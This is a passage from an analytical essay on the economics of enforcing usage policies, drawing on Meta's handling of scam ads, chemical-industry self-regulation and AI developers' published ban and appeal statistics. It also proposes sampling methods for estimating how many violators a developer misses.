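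In May 2025 Meta's staff identified 800 accounts that had run $28 million of policy-violating ads in the previous month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners responsible, and a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that had run $2.8 million of the ads, but first wanted to check that the ad growth staff would not object. Stone said that these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

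### Taiwan raises the penalty

In Taiwan, *F* became much larger than *V* for Meta. In 2023 the government ordered social media platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Regulators gave Meta more time at its request, but were not satisfied with what it did over the following months. In 2024 they demanded that large platforms verify all advertisers. According to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which republished another Reuters investigation, Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad.

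Meta calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth about $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules. At $180,000 per ad, fines on only 1,900 ads would have wiped out that revenue. Taiwan News reported that Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam ads in Taiwan in the first quarter of 2025 alone, though not all of them would have come from unverified advertisers. Meta's staff concluded that the fines would exceed the company's entire profits in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

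Taiwan's actual fines were far smaller than it had threatened. The law allows fines of roughly $7,000 to $345,000, which the government has applied per advertisement, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. The first penalty, in May 2025, was about $16,600 for each of two ads (Taipei Times, 2025). Over the whole year, Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000, less than 0.2% of what the violating ads were worth.

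Low fines could mean that the threat worked, because a company that complies gives regulators little to punish, or that the regulator is timid. Taiwan's own police criticized the digital ministry in 2025 for not yet having fined Meta. The company's decision depends on the penalty it expects, so it may reconsider if it learns that real fines are a tenth of the threatened ones.

Scam ads in Taiwan decreased, although estimates of how much vary. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reported that ads for investment scams fell by 96% over a year and those impersonating someone by 94%. The ministry was measuring particular kinds of scam over a longer period, during which it also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and opened a website where citizens could report them. Meta's lower number is probably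 the better estimate of the effect of verification alone.

Much of the harm moved abroad. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its algorithms showed that advertiser's ads more often to people elsewhere. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would go with it. This made compliance cheaper for Meta than it looked. If blocking an ad loses $100 in Taiwan but brings in another $80 from Brazil and Canada, Meta gives up only $20, though the block would still count as a success in Taiwan's statistics.

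Verifying advertisers everywhere would have stopped this. Meta estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to implement, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue, or as much as $7.9 billion in 2024. It planned to announce the policy in 2025 but then canceled the plan. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures.

In March 2026, Meta promised that verified advertisers would provide 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). When The Record asked why the goal was not 100%, Meta said it preferred a "risk-based approach" and that the rest would come from low-risk businesses.

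The penalties Meta can expect have also grown well beyond the $1 billion in its documents. Rhode Island sued in October 2026, seeking a civil penalty for each violation and the profits from scam ads (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). On December 3, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms this, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover, which would be more than $12 billion based on last year's revenue. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding (Bot Mutiny, *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026).

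A New Mexico judge had already ordered Meta in October to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The case did not concern scam ads and Meta is appealing, but the order makes a forecast of $1 billion look optimistic. The 90% target came after the Reuters articles but before these three actions, so publicity and the prospect of litigation may explain it better than any fine.

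### How the calculation differs for AI developers

The same formula applies to a company that sells access to AI models, but the values in it are likely to be different, with some making enforcement more profitable and others making it less so.

An AI developer usually loses less profit than Meta does by banning a customer who pays the same amount. Showing one more ad costs Meta very little, so an advertiser who pays $100 might bring in $95 of profit. If Lark Street pays an AI developer $100 and answering its requests takes $60 of computing, the developer's profit is only $40. With an expected penalty of $100, the ban threshold is then 40% instead of 95%.

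The threshold falls further when computing capacity is scarce. If another customer is waiting to buy Lark Street's capacity at the same price, the developer loses no revenue by closing the account. *V* is then zero, and if wrongful bans cost nothing extra, any real suspicion is enough to justify a ban. This makes it harder to attribute Anthropic's recent enforcement to principle. The company stepped up enforcement in the same quarter that it was paying high prices for short-term capacity, so cutting off heavy users probably cost it less than usual. Its enforcement when it has spare capacity will be better evidence, because closing accounts will then lose it revenue.

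However, a shortage of chips makes looking for violators more expensive. Developers screen traffic with AI models, which run on the same kind of chips that serve customers. Meta's order to its safety staff to use fewer computers shows what can happen when another part of the company wants them. A young company may also value revenue beyond the profit it brings, because investors often judge such companies by how fast they grow. For a developer about to sell shares, $100 from Lark Street could be worth more than the $40 left after costs.

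Business customers affect both *F* and *r*. A bank that uses a model to answer its clients' questions may switch suppliers if the developer is in the news for helping to track dissidents. Liu and colleagues describe a similar motive in Madio and Quinn's model, in which a platform moderates content to attract advertisers who care where their ads appear. But the same bank would be furious if the developer closed its account by mistake and its service went down. If a wrongful ban costs the developer $1,000, Lark Street's threshold rises from 40% back to about 95%. Business customers may also object to close monitoring, as some of Amazon's did when Anthropic wanted to keep and review their traffic.

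Bans can also send a customer elsewhere, as Taiwan's rules did. If Lark Street moves to a rival developer, the original developer loses all the revenue and the activists are no safer. If Lark Street comes back through a reseller or a writing assistant built on the same model, the original developer keeps much of the revenue. A developer with many sales channels is in something like Meta's position in Taiwan, unless it bans the customer from all of them.

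The biggest difference is probably that harm from AI models is harder to trace. A person who loses money to a scam on Facebook often knows which ad they clicked, and Taiwan's government can scan the ads itself. An activist whom the police detain at an airport can't tell that a language model compiled their file, let alone which company made the model. Customers who copy a model to build a competing one are an exception, because the developer itself bears the harm.

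Suppose the developer would lose $10 million in fines and departing customers if the public learned about Lark Street, and the chance of this is 1 in 1,000. The expected penalty is then $10,000. If Lark Street brings in $40,000 of profit a year, a developer that cared only about money would keep it, even after a reviewer had seen the dossiers. For the developer to ban Lark Street when only 50% sure of a violation, the chance of discovery would have to be more than 1 in 125, assuming a wrongful ban loses the developer nothing beyond that profit.

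## What industry self-regulation has and has not achieved

A developer that would profit from keeping Lark Street as a customer can still promise, perhaps sincerely, to ban customers like it. Companies in other industries have made similar promises for decades, often jointly through a trade association. Economists call this industry self-regulation. The American chemical industry's record is unusually well documented because federal law made most of its plants report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers could check the promises against the reports.

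### Responsible Care: a promise without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

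The program required little of its members, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

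King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

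The second result is shakier than the first. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so a typical member could have truthfully advertised a large reduction since joining, even though non-members were doing at least as well.

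This comparison could understate Responsible Care's effect if the program also led non-members to improve. Non-members' improvement did speed up after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the program may have turned public attention toward them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) raised a similar problem with voluntary programs in general. Every polluter faces the threat of regulation, so the differences between participants and non-participants may shrink. The EPA called the evidence on national programs mixed.

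Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Safer companies might have been more willing to join, so the study looked at firms that joined because of regulatory pressure over pollution, which should not have directly affected accidents. By this method, membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the program gave a lower estimate of 0.66, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

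A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which would destroy its plant and injure its workers, but people living nearby bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Similarly, customers who copy a developer's model harm the developer itself, so its promise to stop them deserves more trust than its promise to stop Lark Street.

### Why dirtier companies join, and why members hold back

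A scheme that can't turn away bad companies tends to attract them, a problem economists call adverse selection. A heavy polluter gains more from a respectable label than a clean company does. If one of the polluter's plants later has an accident, it can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. However, King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies kept joining in large numbers or that clean ones left because of them.

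Members also have a reason to leave enforcement to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that an industry often suffers collectively when self-regulation fails. Suppose ten AI developers each have one customer like Lark Street, worth $40,000 a year in profit. Each customer has a 1% chance of causing a scandal that the public blames on the whole industry, costing every developer $1 million. Banning its own customer would cost a developer $40,000 and save it only $10,000 in expected losses, so it keeps the customer. If all ten do this, each expects to lose $100,000, more than twice what it earned.

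A developer that keeps customers who violate its usage policies is free riding on the reputation that other developers' enforcement protects. An industry association could stop this by fining members that do it, but antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. The problem would be smaller if the public blamed only the developer responsible, which requires someone to find out whose model was used.

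Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, helped protect the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, but that this harm decreased once the industry had set up the program. A promise can therefore lower the expected penalty for misconduct before anyone has checked whether companies are keeping it. If regulators and customers scrutinize a developer less because it has published a strict policy, they weaken its financial incentive to enforce that policy.

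### Adding outside auditors

The association first tried peer review, in 1996. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that its effect on openness was disappointing. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organization, had telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that Responsible Care required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When callers repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

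In 2002 the association decided to bring in independent auditors. An industry representative responded to King and Lenox's findings by citing new outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, accredited firms audited members' headquarters and plants, and each company had to renew its certificate every three years.

Economists have not detected any benefit from these audits. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other plants after certification became mandatory. They found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,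 found no such effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small improvement, but the association had presented certification as a major reform.

The auditors examined management systems, not emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that a company needed procedures for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but did not have to reach any particular level of pollution. An auditor who examined an AI developer in the same way could confirm that it had a written ban policy, trained reviewers and an appeals form without ever learning that Lark Street's account had been open for eight months.

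Certification has a better record elsewhere. Vidovic and her coauthors single out two studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that was the model for Responsible Care's audits. In both, certified facilities reduced their pollution more than others did. The results may differ because facilities usually choose to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas the chemical association imposed its version on every member, including those that had joined mainly for the label.

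### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep their commitments to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

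Toffel and Short (2008) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinized them less. They found both effects at facilities with clean records, but no evidence of either at facilities with worse records. Voluntary promises therefore seem more reliable from companies that have given regulators little trouble than from the companies regulators most need to change.

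The finding about threats seems to conflict with King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions from well-informed outsiders. The two may be compatible, because a company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty has what it wanted once it signs, whereas routine inspection and a regulator's general power to punish continue afterwards.

American nuclear power had both inspection and a regulator that could shut plants down. Joseph Rees, who studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of plant operators, judged that the association had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Nuclear operators also had less reason to cut corners than AI developers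 do, because regulation limited economic competition among the operators.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed the features of programs that work, including pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, an impartial check on compliance, and a way to revise the rules. The check can be simple. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission tested video-game retailers by sending teenagers to buy adult-rated games.

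Where those conditions hold, self-regulation has advantages. An industry can write rules without waiting for a legislature, and it often understands the technology better than lawmakers do. Its rules can also require things that the law does not. Vidovic and her coauthors report that government regulation covered only 13% of the activities in Responsible Care in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

AI developers' usage policies also prohibit some legal uses. Anthropic, for example, bans predictive policing, which is legal in many places. If the police forces that buy Lark Street's dossiers are acting lawfully in their own countries, courts there may have no grounds to stop them, and the developer's policy could be the only rule that protects the activists. A regulator who gave no weight to voluntary rules would overlook that protection.

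### Hong Kong's anti-scam charter

A voluntary rule can also leave the public worse off if it replaces a binding one. In 2025 Hong Kong's financial regulators considered stricter measures against financial scams on social media. According to the internal documents described by Interaksyon, Meta's staff helped the regulators draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter" to preempt these measures. They coordinated with Google, which also signed it, to present a "united front". In July a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. The lobbyist wrote that the charter's final wording "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development".

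A Google spokesperson said the company had signed voluntarily, after dealing directly with the regulators, because it believed the charter would benefit customers. This is believable because Google had much less to fear from a verification rule than Meta did. Google had announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90%.

Hong Kong's regulators replied that advertiser verification is one of many ways to protect investors, and that the regulators involved in the charter had no authority to require it. If so, the charter prevented less regulation than the lobbyist claimed, and lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their victories to colleagues. But regulators can ask lawmakers for authority they lack, and lawmakers may see less need to act once companies have signed a charter. Taiwan's binding rule did get Meta to verify its advertisers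 there.

Other documents suggest that Meta valued voluntary promises partly for this reason. It had adopted a "reactive only" stance, under which it would accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. But in November 2024, its staff discussed announcing a goal of verifying every advertiser "in order to better negotiate with lawmakers". Meta could then roll out verification in stages and "set our own definitions" of it. Stone, Meta's spokesman, disputed that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

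A regulator can test a voluntary code before accepting it by asking each company what new steps it will take. If the lobbyist was right, Meta would have had none to list in Hong Kong.

### Scoring AI companies' promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score how well they kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and Meta, all scored at least 60%.

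These scores measure the conduct that companies disclosed. A company could score badly because it did nothing, or because it did the work and published little about it. The White House had created no mechanism to check, and some commitments were so vague that it was hard to tell what would satisfy them. (The White House Accord of September 2026, a newer set of voluntary commitments, has led six companies to agree to hire outside auditors.)

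Even a score of 100% would reveal little about a developer's treatment of Lark Street. Klyman points out that the 2023 commitments required companies to report appropriate and inappropriate uses of their models, but not to enforce their usage policies. Governments can require more. Rules that China adopted in July 2023 require providers to act against customers who use their services for illegal activities, with measures such as warnings, limits and suspension.

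Developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to prevent their most powerful models from causing catastrophes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

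Those standards are demanding for a young industry, but that only partly explains the low scores. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the best existing practices and the median score was widest on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best governance practices would have earned 75%, while the median was 20%. Companies can borrow most of these practices from older industries without solving any scientific problem.

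Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit, in which employees check whether the rest of the company follows its own rules. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the published frameworks, so the scores do not show whether a developer has an audit department or acts on its findings. The frameworks also deal with dangers such as biological weapons and do not cover most violations of a usage policy. But a company's auditors would be the natural people to question why a prohibited customer paying $20 million a year still had an account, and most developers had not publicly committed to giving auditors any role, even in preventing catastrophes.

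*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assessed the design of AI developers' voluntary commitments, including their safety frameworks, rather than how well companies kept them. It found these commitments weaker than every other way of governing AI it examined, rating them "failing" on four of six measures and "strained" on the other two. By contrast, it rated the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI in medicine "strained" on one measure and adequate or strong on the rest. It noted, among other weaknesses, that companies can revise their commitments unilaterally and that when one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

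Some revisions are hard for outsiders to notice. *Silent Revision* (2026) tracked changes to the frameworks and checked whether developers had disclosed them. When Anthropic removed a commitment about deleting model weights, it announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments as a class, but did not mention this one. Anthropic had explained that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable", and these may well be worth more than commitments a company can't keep. But its wording on security checks also became less specific. It had earlier said it expected "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls", but in a later companion document it said only that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

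An outsider could have checked the earlier version by asking how many controls the auditors sampled and how many failed, whereas almost any review would satisfy the later one. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The law makes developers' promises somewhat enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to write them too vaguely to be enforced.

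## Turning a promise to enforce into measures, and reading the company's own figures

A developer that closes one account a year can truthfully say it enforces its usage policy. To judge the enforcement, an outsider has to split that promise into narrower claims that could turn out to be false: few customers break the rules, the developer finds most of those who do, it acts quickly, it treats large customers the same as small ones, and banned customers stay out.

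Each claim needs its own measure, calculated once by counting accounts and again by counting money.

| Claim | Measured by account | Measured by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Few customers break the rules (prevalence) | Violators' share of a random sample of active accounts | Violators' share of revenue |
| The developer finds most violators (detection rate) | Violators found ÷ (violators found + violators missed) | The same, weighting each violator by what it pays |
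| It acts quickly | Days from the first credible warning until the violation stops | Money the violator pays between those dates |
| It treats large and small customers alike | Share of confirmed violators stopped within 30 days, separately for large and small accounts | Share of violating revenue stopped within 30 days, for the same two groups |
| Banned customers stay out | Share of banned customers who are back within six months | What they spend after returning ÷ what they spent before |

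If response time is measured from when a reviewer opens a case, a company can leave warnings unread for months and still look fast. Reuters reporting on Meta, republished by the Pulitzer Prizes, describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose account was hacked. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before taking the account offline. By then the hacker had defrauded at least five people she had worked with. A Meta employee circulated a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later.

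Averages can hide the slow cases that matter most. If a developer stops 99 small violators in one day each but takes 180 days to stop one that pays $500,000 a month, its average is 2.8 days, even though it collected about $3 million from that customer in the meantime.

A developer can have a good reason to keep a large customer's account open, since the customer may have thousands of employees, only one of whom broke a rule. Anyone comparing large and small customers should therefore match violations of similar severity and check whether they stopped. The hundreds of strikes against Meta's biggest spenders would be less damning if those spenders had stopped running scam ads as quickly as small advertisers did.

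Returns by banned customers are the hardest to measure, because a developer can count only the ones it recognizes, and a developer that recognized none would report a perfect score. A better method is to pick perhaps 200 banned businesses at random and have investigators search for each one in ownership records, payment details and new accounts. If Lark Street were in the sample, the investigators would look for its sister firms.

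### Estimating how many violators a developer missed

A developer might announce that it closed 100,000 accounts last quarter for breaking its rules. That could be nearly all of the violators or a small fraction of them. To find out, the developer has to examine the accounts it left open.

It has 20 million active accounts, so it draws 10,000 at random and has reviewers examine each one. They find 50 violators, or 0.5%. If the sample is typical, then:

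violators missed = 20,000,000 × 50 ÷ 10,000 = 100,000

detection rate = 100,000 ÷ (100,000 + 100,000) = 50%

Another random sample might have contained 40 violators or 60. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.14 percentage points. The developer therefore missed roughly 72,000 to 128,000 violators, and its detection rate is between 44% and 58%. Quadrupling the sample would halve the margin.

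The same announcement of 100,000 closures is consistent with very different detection rates. The rate would have been about 91% if the sample had contained 5 violators, and about 9% if it had contained 500.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose they overlook 20% of real violators and wrongly flag 0.2% of honest accounts. About 20 of the 50 flagged accounts would then be honest. The other 30 would be 80% of the real violators in the sample, so the sample would contain about 38 violators, which implies 75,000 missed accounts and a detection rate of 57%. If reviewers wrongly flagged 0.5% of honest accounts, all 50 flags could be mistakes. A second reviewer should therefore check every flagged account, and some of the cleared ones, without knowing the first reviewer's answer.

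Some accounts can't be reviewed properly, such as those of customers with zero data retention. If these make up 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts sampled and reviewers find 50 violators among the rest, the violating share of the sample could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10.5%. A developer that drops such accounts from the calculation without saying so is assuming that they violate the policy at the same rate as the others.

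Random samples will usually miss rare violations, however severe. If 20 of the 20 million accounts belonged to people designing biological weapons, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one. If the sample included none, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that there were fewer than about 6,000 such accounts. For rare, severe violations, a developer should sample much more heavily among accounts that its screening software considers risky, and report the results separately from those for spam and other common violations.

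Large customers are rare too. If 250 of a developer's 20 million accounts belong to very large customers, a random sample of 10,000 accounts has an 88% chance of including none of them. Financial auditors address this problem by picking dollars of revenue at random, instead of accounts, and examining the customer who paid each one. A customer providing 5% of revenue would supply about 500 of every 10,000 sampled dollars, so auditors would be practically certain to examine it. The developer could also review all 250 of its very large customers.

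### Anthropic's counts of bans and appeals

Anthropic has published enforcement counts for four consecutive half-years: the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and the first half of 2026. The last row of the table comes from the report on the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals |
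|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic may have become stricter or better at detecting violations, but it also had far more customers, and a single spammer can open thousands of accounts automatically. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled, which could mean that Anthropic was banning people on weaker evidence or granting appeals more readily.

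The counts may not cover the same things from one report to the next. In its reports up to mid-2025, Anthropic described these bans as enforcement of its usage policy. In the report on the second half of 2025, it also mentioned its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. Readers can't tell whether the earlier counts also included bans under those terms and rules.

Anthropic's child safety figures show more clearly how detection affects a count. It reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. For the first period, Anthropic described matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. For the second, it had added classifiers, which can also recognize uncataloged images. Some of the eightfold rise probably came from the new method, so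 we can't conclude that abuse grew eightfold.

Appeals give only a rough idea of how many honest customers a developer bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. If the people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes. If everyone who didn't appeal was correctly banned, it made about 42,000. The true number is probably closer to 42,000, since spammers have little reason to appeal, but the reports don't include enough information to be sure.

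Appeals also correct only one kind of error. Nobody appeals when a developer wrongly keeps a customer like Lark Street.

European law has produced some further disclosure. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's detection systems and how it handles user reports. But the report covers only certain features of the Claude app, so it excludes businesses that buy API access, such as Lark Street.

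### Reports about individual cases

Anthropic also publishes reports on misuse it has caught. It lists three from 2025, including one on what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. OpenAI publishes similar reports. These reports are good evidence that a developer employs people who can find skilled violators, and they help other companies recognize the violators' methods.

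Readers can't tell from the published cases how often the developer succeeds, because the developer chooses which cases to publish. It also leaves out the customers it would find most awkward to discuss. A company could describe a dozen hacking groups that each paid it very little and never mention an established business that paid it millions.

These reports would be far more useful if they showed when the developer first had grounds for suspicion, when it stopped the violation, and how much the customer paid in between. Outsiders could then at least calculate how quickly the developer acted in the published cases, though it probably acted faster in those than it usually does.

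### How developers scored on disclosing enforcement

Anthropic discloses more about enforcement than most of its competitors. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The two indicators on usage policy enforcement are whether the developer explains its methods and whether it publishes statistics.

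Those two enforcement indicators belong to a group of five on usage policies. All 13 companies earned the two points for stating who may use their models and for what. The fifth indicator covers differences between regions. Each company's published group score therefore limits how many enforcement points it could have earned.

| Points out of 5 | Companies | Enforcement points out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
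| 5 | Anthropic | 2 |
| 4 | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | Meta | 0 |

The group's average score was 69%, one of the highest in the index, but much of that came from points for publishing the rules. On the other three indicators, the companies earned 19 of a possible 39 points.

Even a full score requires little. The statistics indicator measures only whether a developer discloses enforcement statistics, so a developer can satisfy it with a count of bans and no estimate of how many violators it missed.

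Across all 100 indicators, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. This doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because Wan and colleagues had made many indicators stricter, kept only nine unchanged and scored a different set of companies. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, and some had withdrawn information. In 2024, OpenAI described a mix of reviewers and automated systems that could lead to warnings, suspensions and bans, and said it investigated unusual API traffic. The corresponding passage in 2025 mentioned only that a model could refuse to create an image. A refusal like that stops one picture and leaves the customer's account open. (OpenAI does describe warnings and account closures on other pages.)

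### What social media platforms report

Wan and colleagues based their enforcement indicators partly on the reports that social media platforms publish, some of which estimate prevalence. YouTube announced in 2021 that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules. Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech.

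Facebook's figure is lower, but it covers only one kind of violation, and each company applied its own rules. The figures are better for tracking each platform over time than for comparing the two, as long as the platform's rules and methods stay the same.

Both platforms count views, so a violating video that a million people watch counts far more than one that nobody sees. This makes sense for social media, where the harm depends largely on the audience, but it would work badly for AI developers, because a dossier from Lark Street may have a single reader, a police officer. The share of accounts, requests or revenue that involves violations would be more informative.

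Readers can also learn little about a platform's paying customers from a low prevalence figure for posts. Meta's 10.1% projection for scams and banned goods was an internal figure, as was its estimate that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

Stone, Meta's spokesman, responded with different measures: the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025, and user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The 134 million can't be compared with the 15 billion, because Meta may show one ad to thousands of people. The fall in reports is better evidence of progress, but reports also fall when users give up on making them. Meta's users might well have given up, because in 2023 the company was dismissing 96% of valid reports about scam messages, and its staff hoped only to get this down to 75%.

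### Harm that the rules don't cover

All these measures depend on what the company counts as a violation. In late 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its rules. The other 77%, they wrote, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included ads for fake concert tickets and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent major technology companies.

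A reviewer who followed Meta's rules exactly would have counted about 34 of the 146 scams and marked the other 112 as acceptable. Meta's measured prevalence would then have been less than a quarter of the real figure.

But the police did not choose their examples at random. If Meta was already removing most scams that clearly broke its rules, the ones left for the police to find would tend to be those the rules didn't cover. The rules may therefore cover well over 23% of scams overall. Some of the scams the rules don't cover would also be hard to ban without hurting honest businesses. One of the police's examples was an offer of 80% off a designer brand, and real shops sometimes hold sales like that.

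Other gaps are harder to excuse. In April 2025, Meta's staff found that someone posing as Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads. One employee noted that the company's existing rules would not have caught the account. Stone said Meta had removed the ads for other reasons.

Individual words in an AI developer's policy can have the same effect. OpenAI prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". If Lark Street added arrest records to its dossiers, it could argue that its predictions no longer rested solely on traits or profiling. It would still need OpenAI's approval for law enforcement use, but a reviewer who checked only the rule on prediction might clear it.

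Reviewers can measure this gap by judging every sampled account against both the developer's rules and a fixed outside definition, such as the legal definition of fraud. If 50 accounts in a sample break the rules and 200 meet the outside definition, the developer's prevalence figure is low largely because its rules are worded narrowly.

Developers should also report separately how many private exceptions they have granted and how much revenue comes from them. When a developer approves a use that its public policy forbids, the customer no longer counts as a violator, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

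### Comparing two versions of a policy

A developer can also reduce its measured violations by rewriting its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both revised theirs in November 2026. Anthropic's revision made some rules stricter and others looser, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The table lists some of the changes and how each might affect the figures if customers behaved as before.

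| Developer | Before November 2026 | After | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It may act if it learns of a violation | It may act if it suspects one | More bans |
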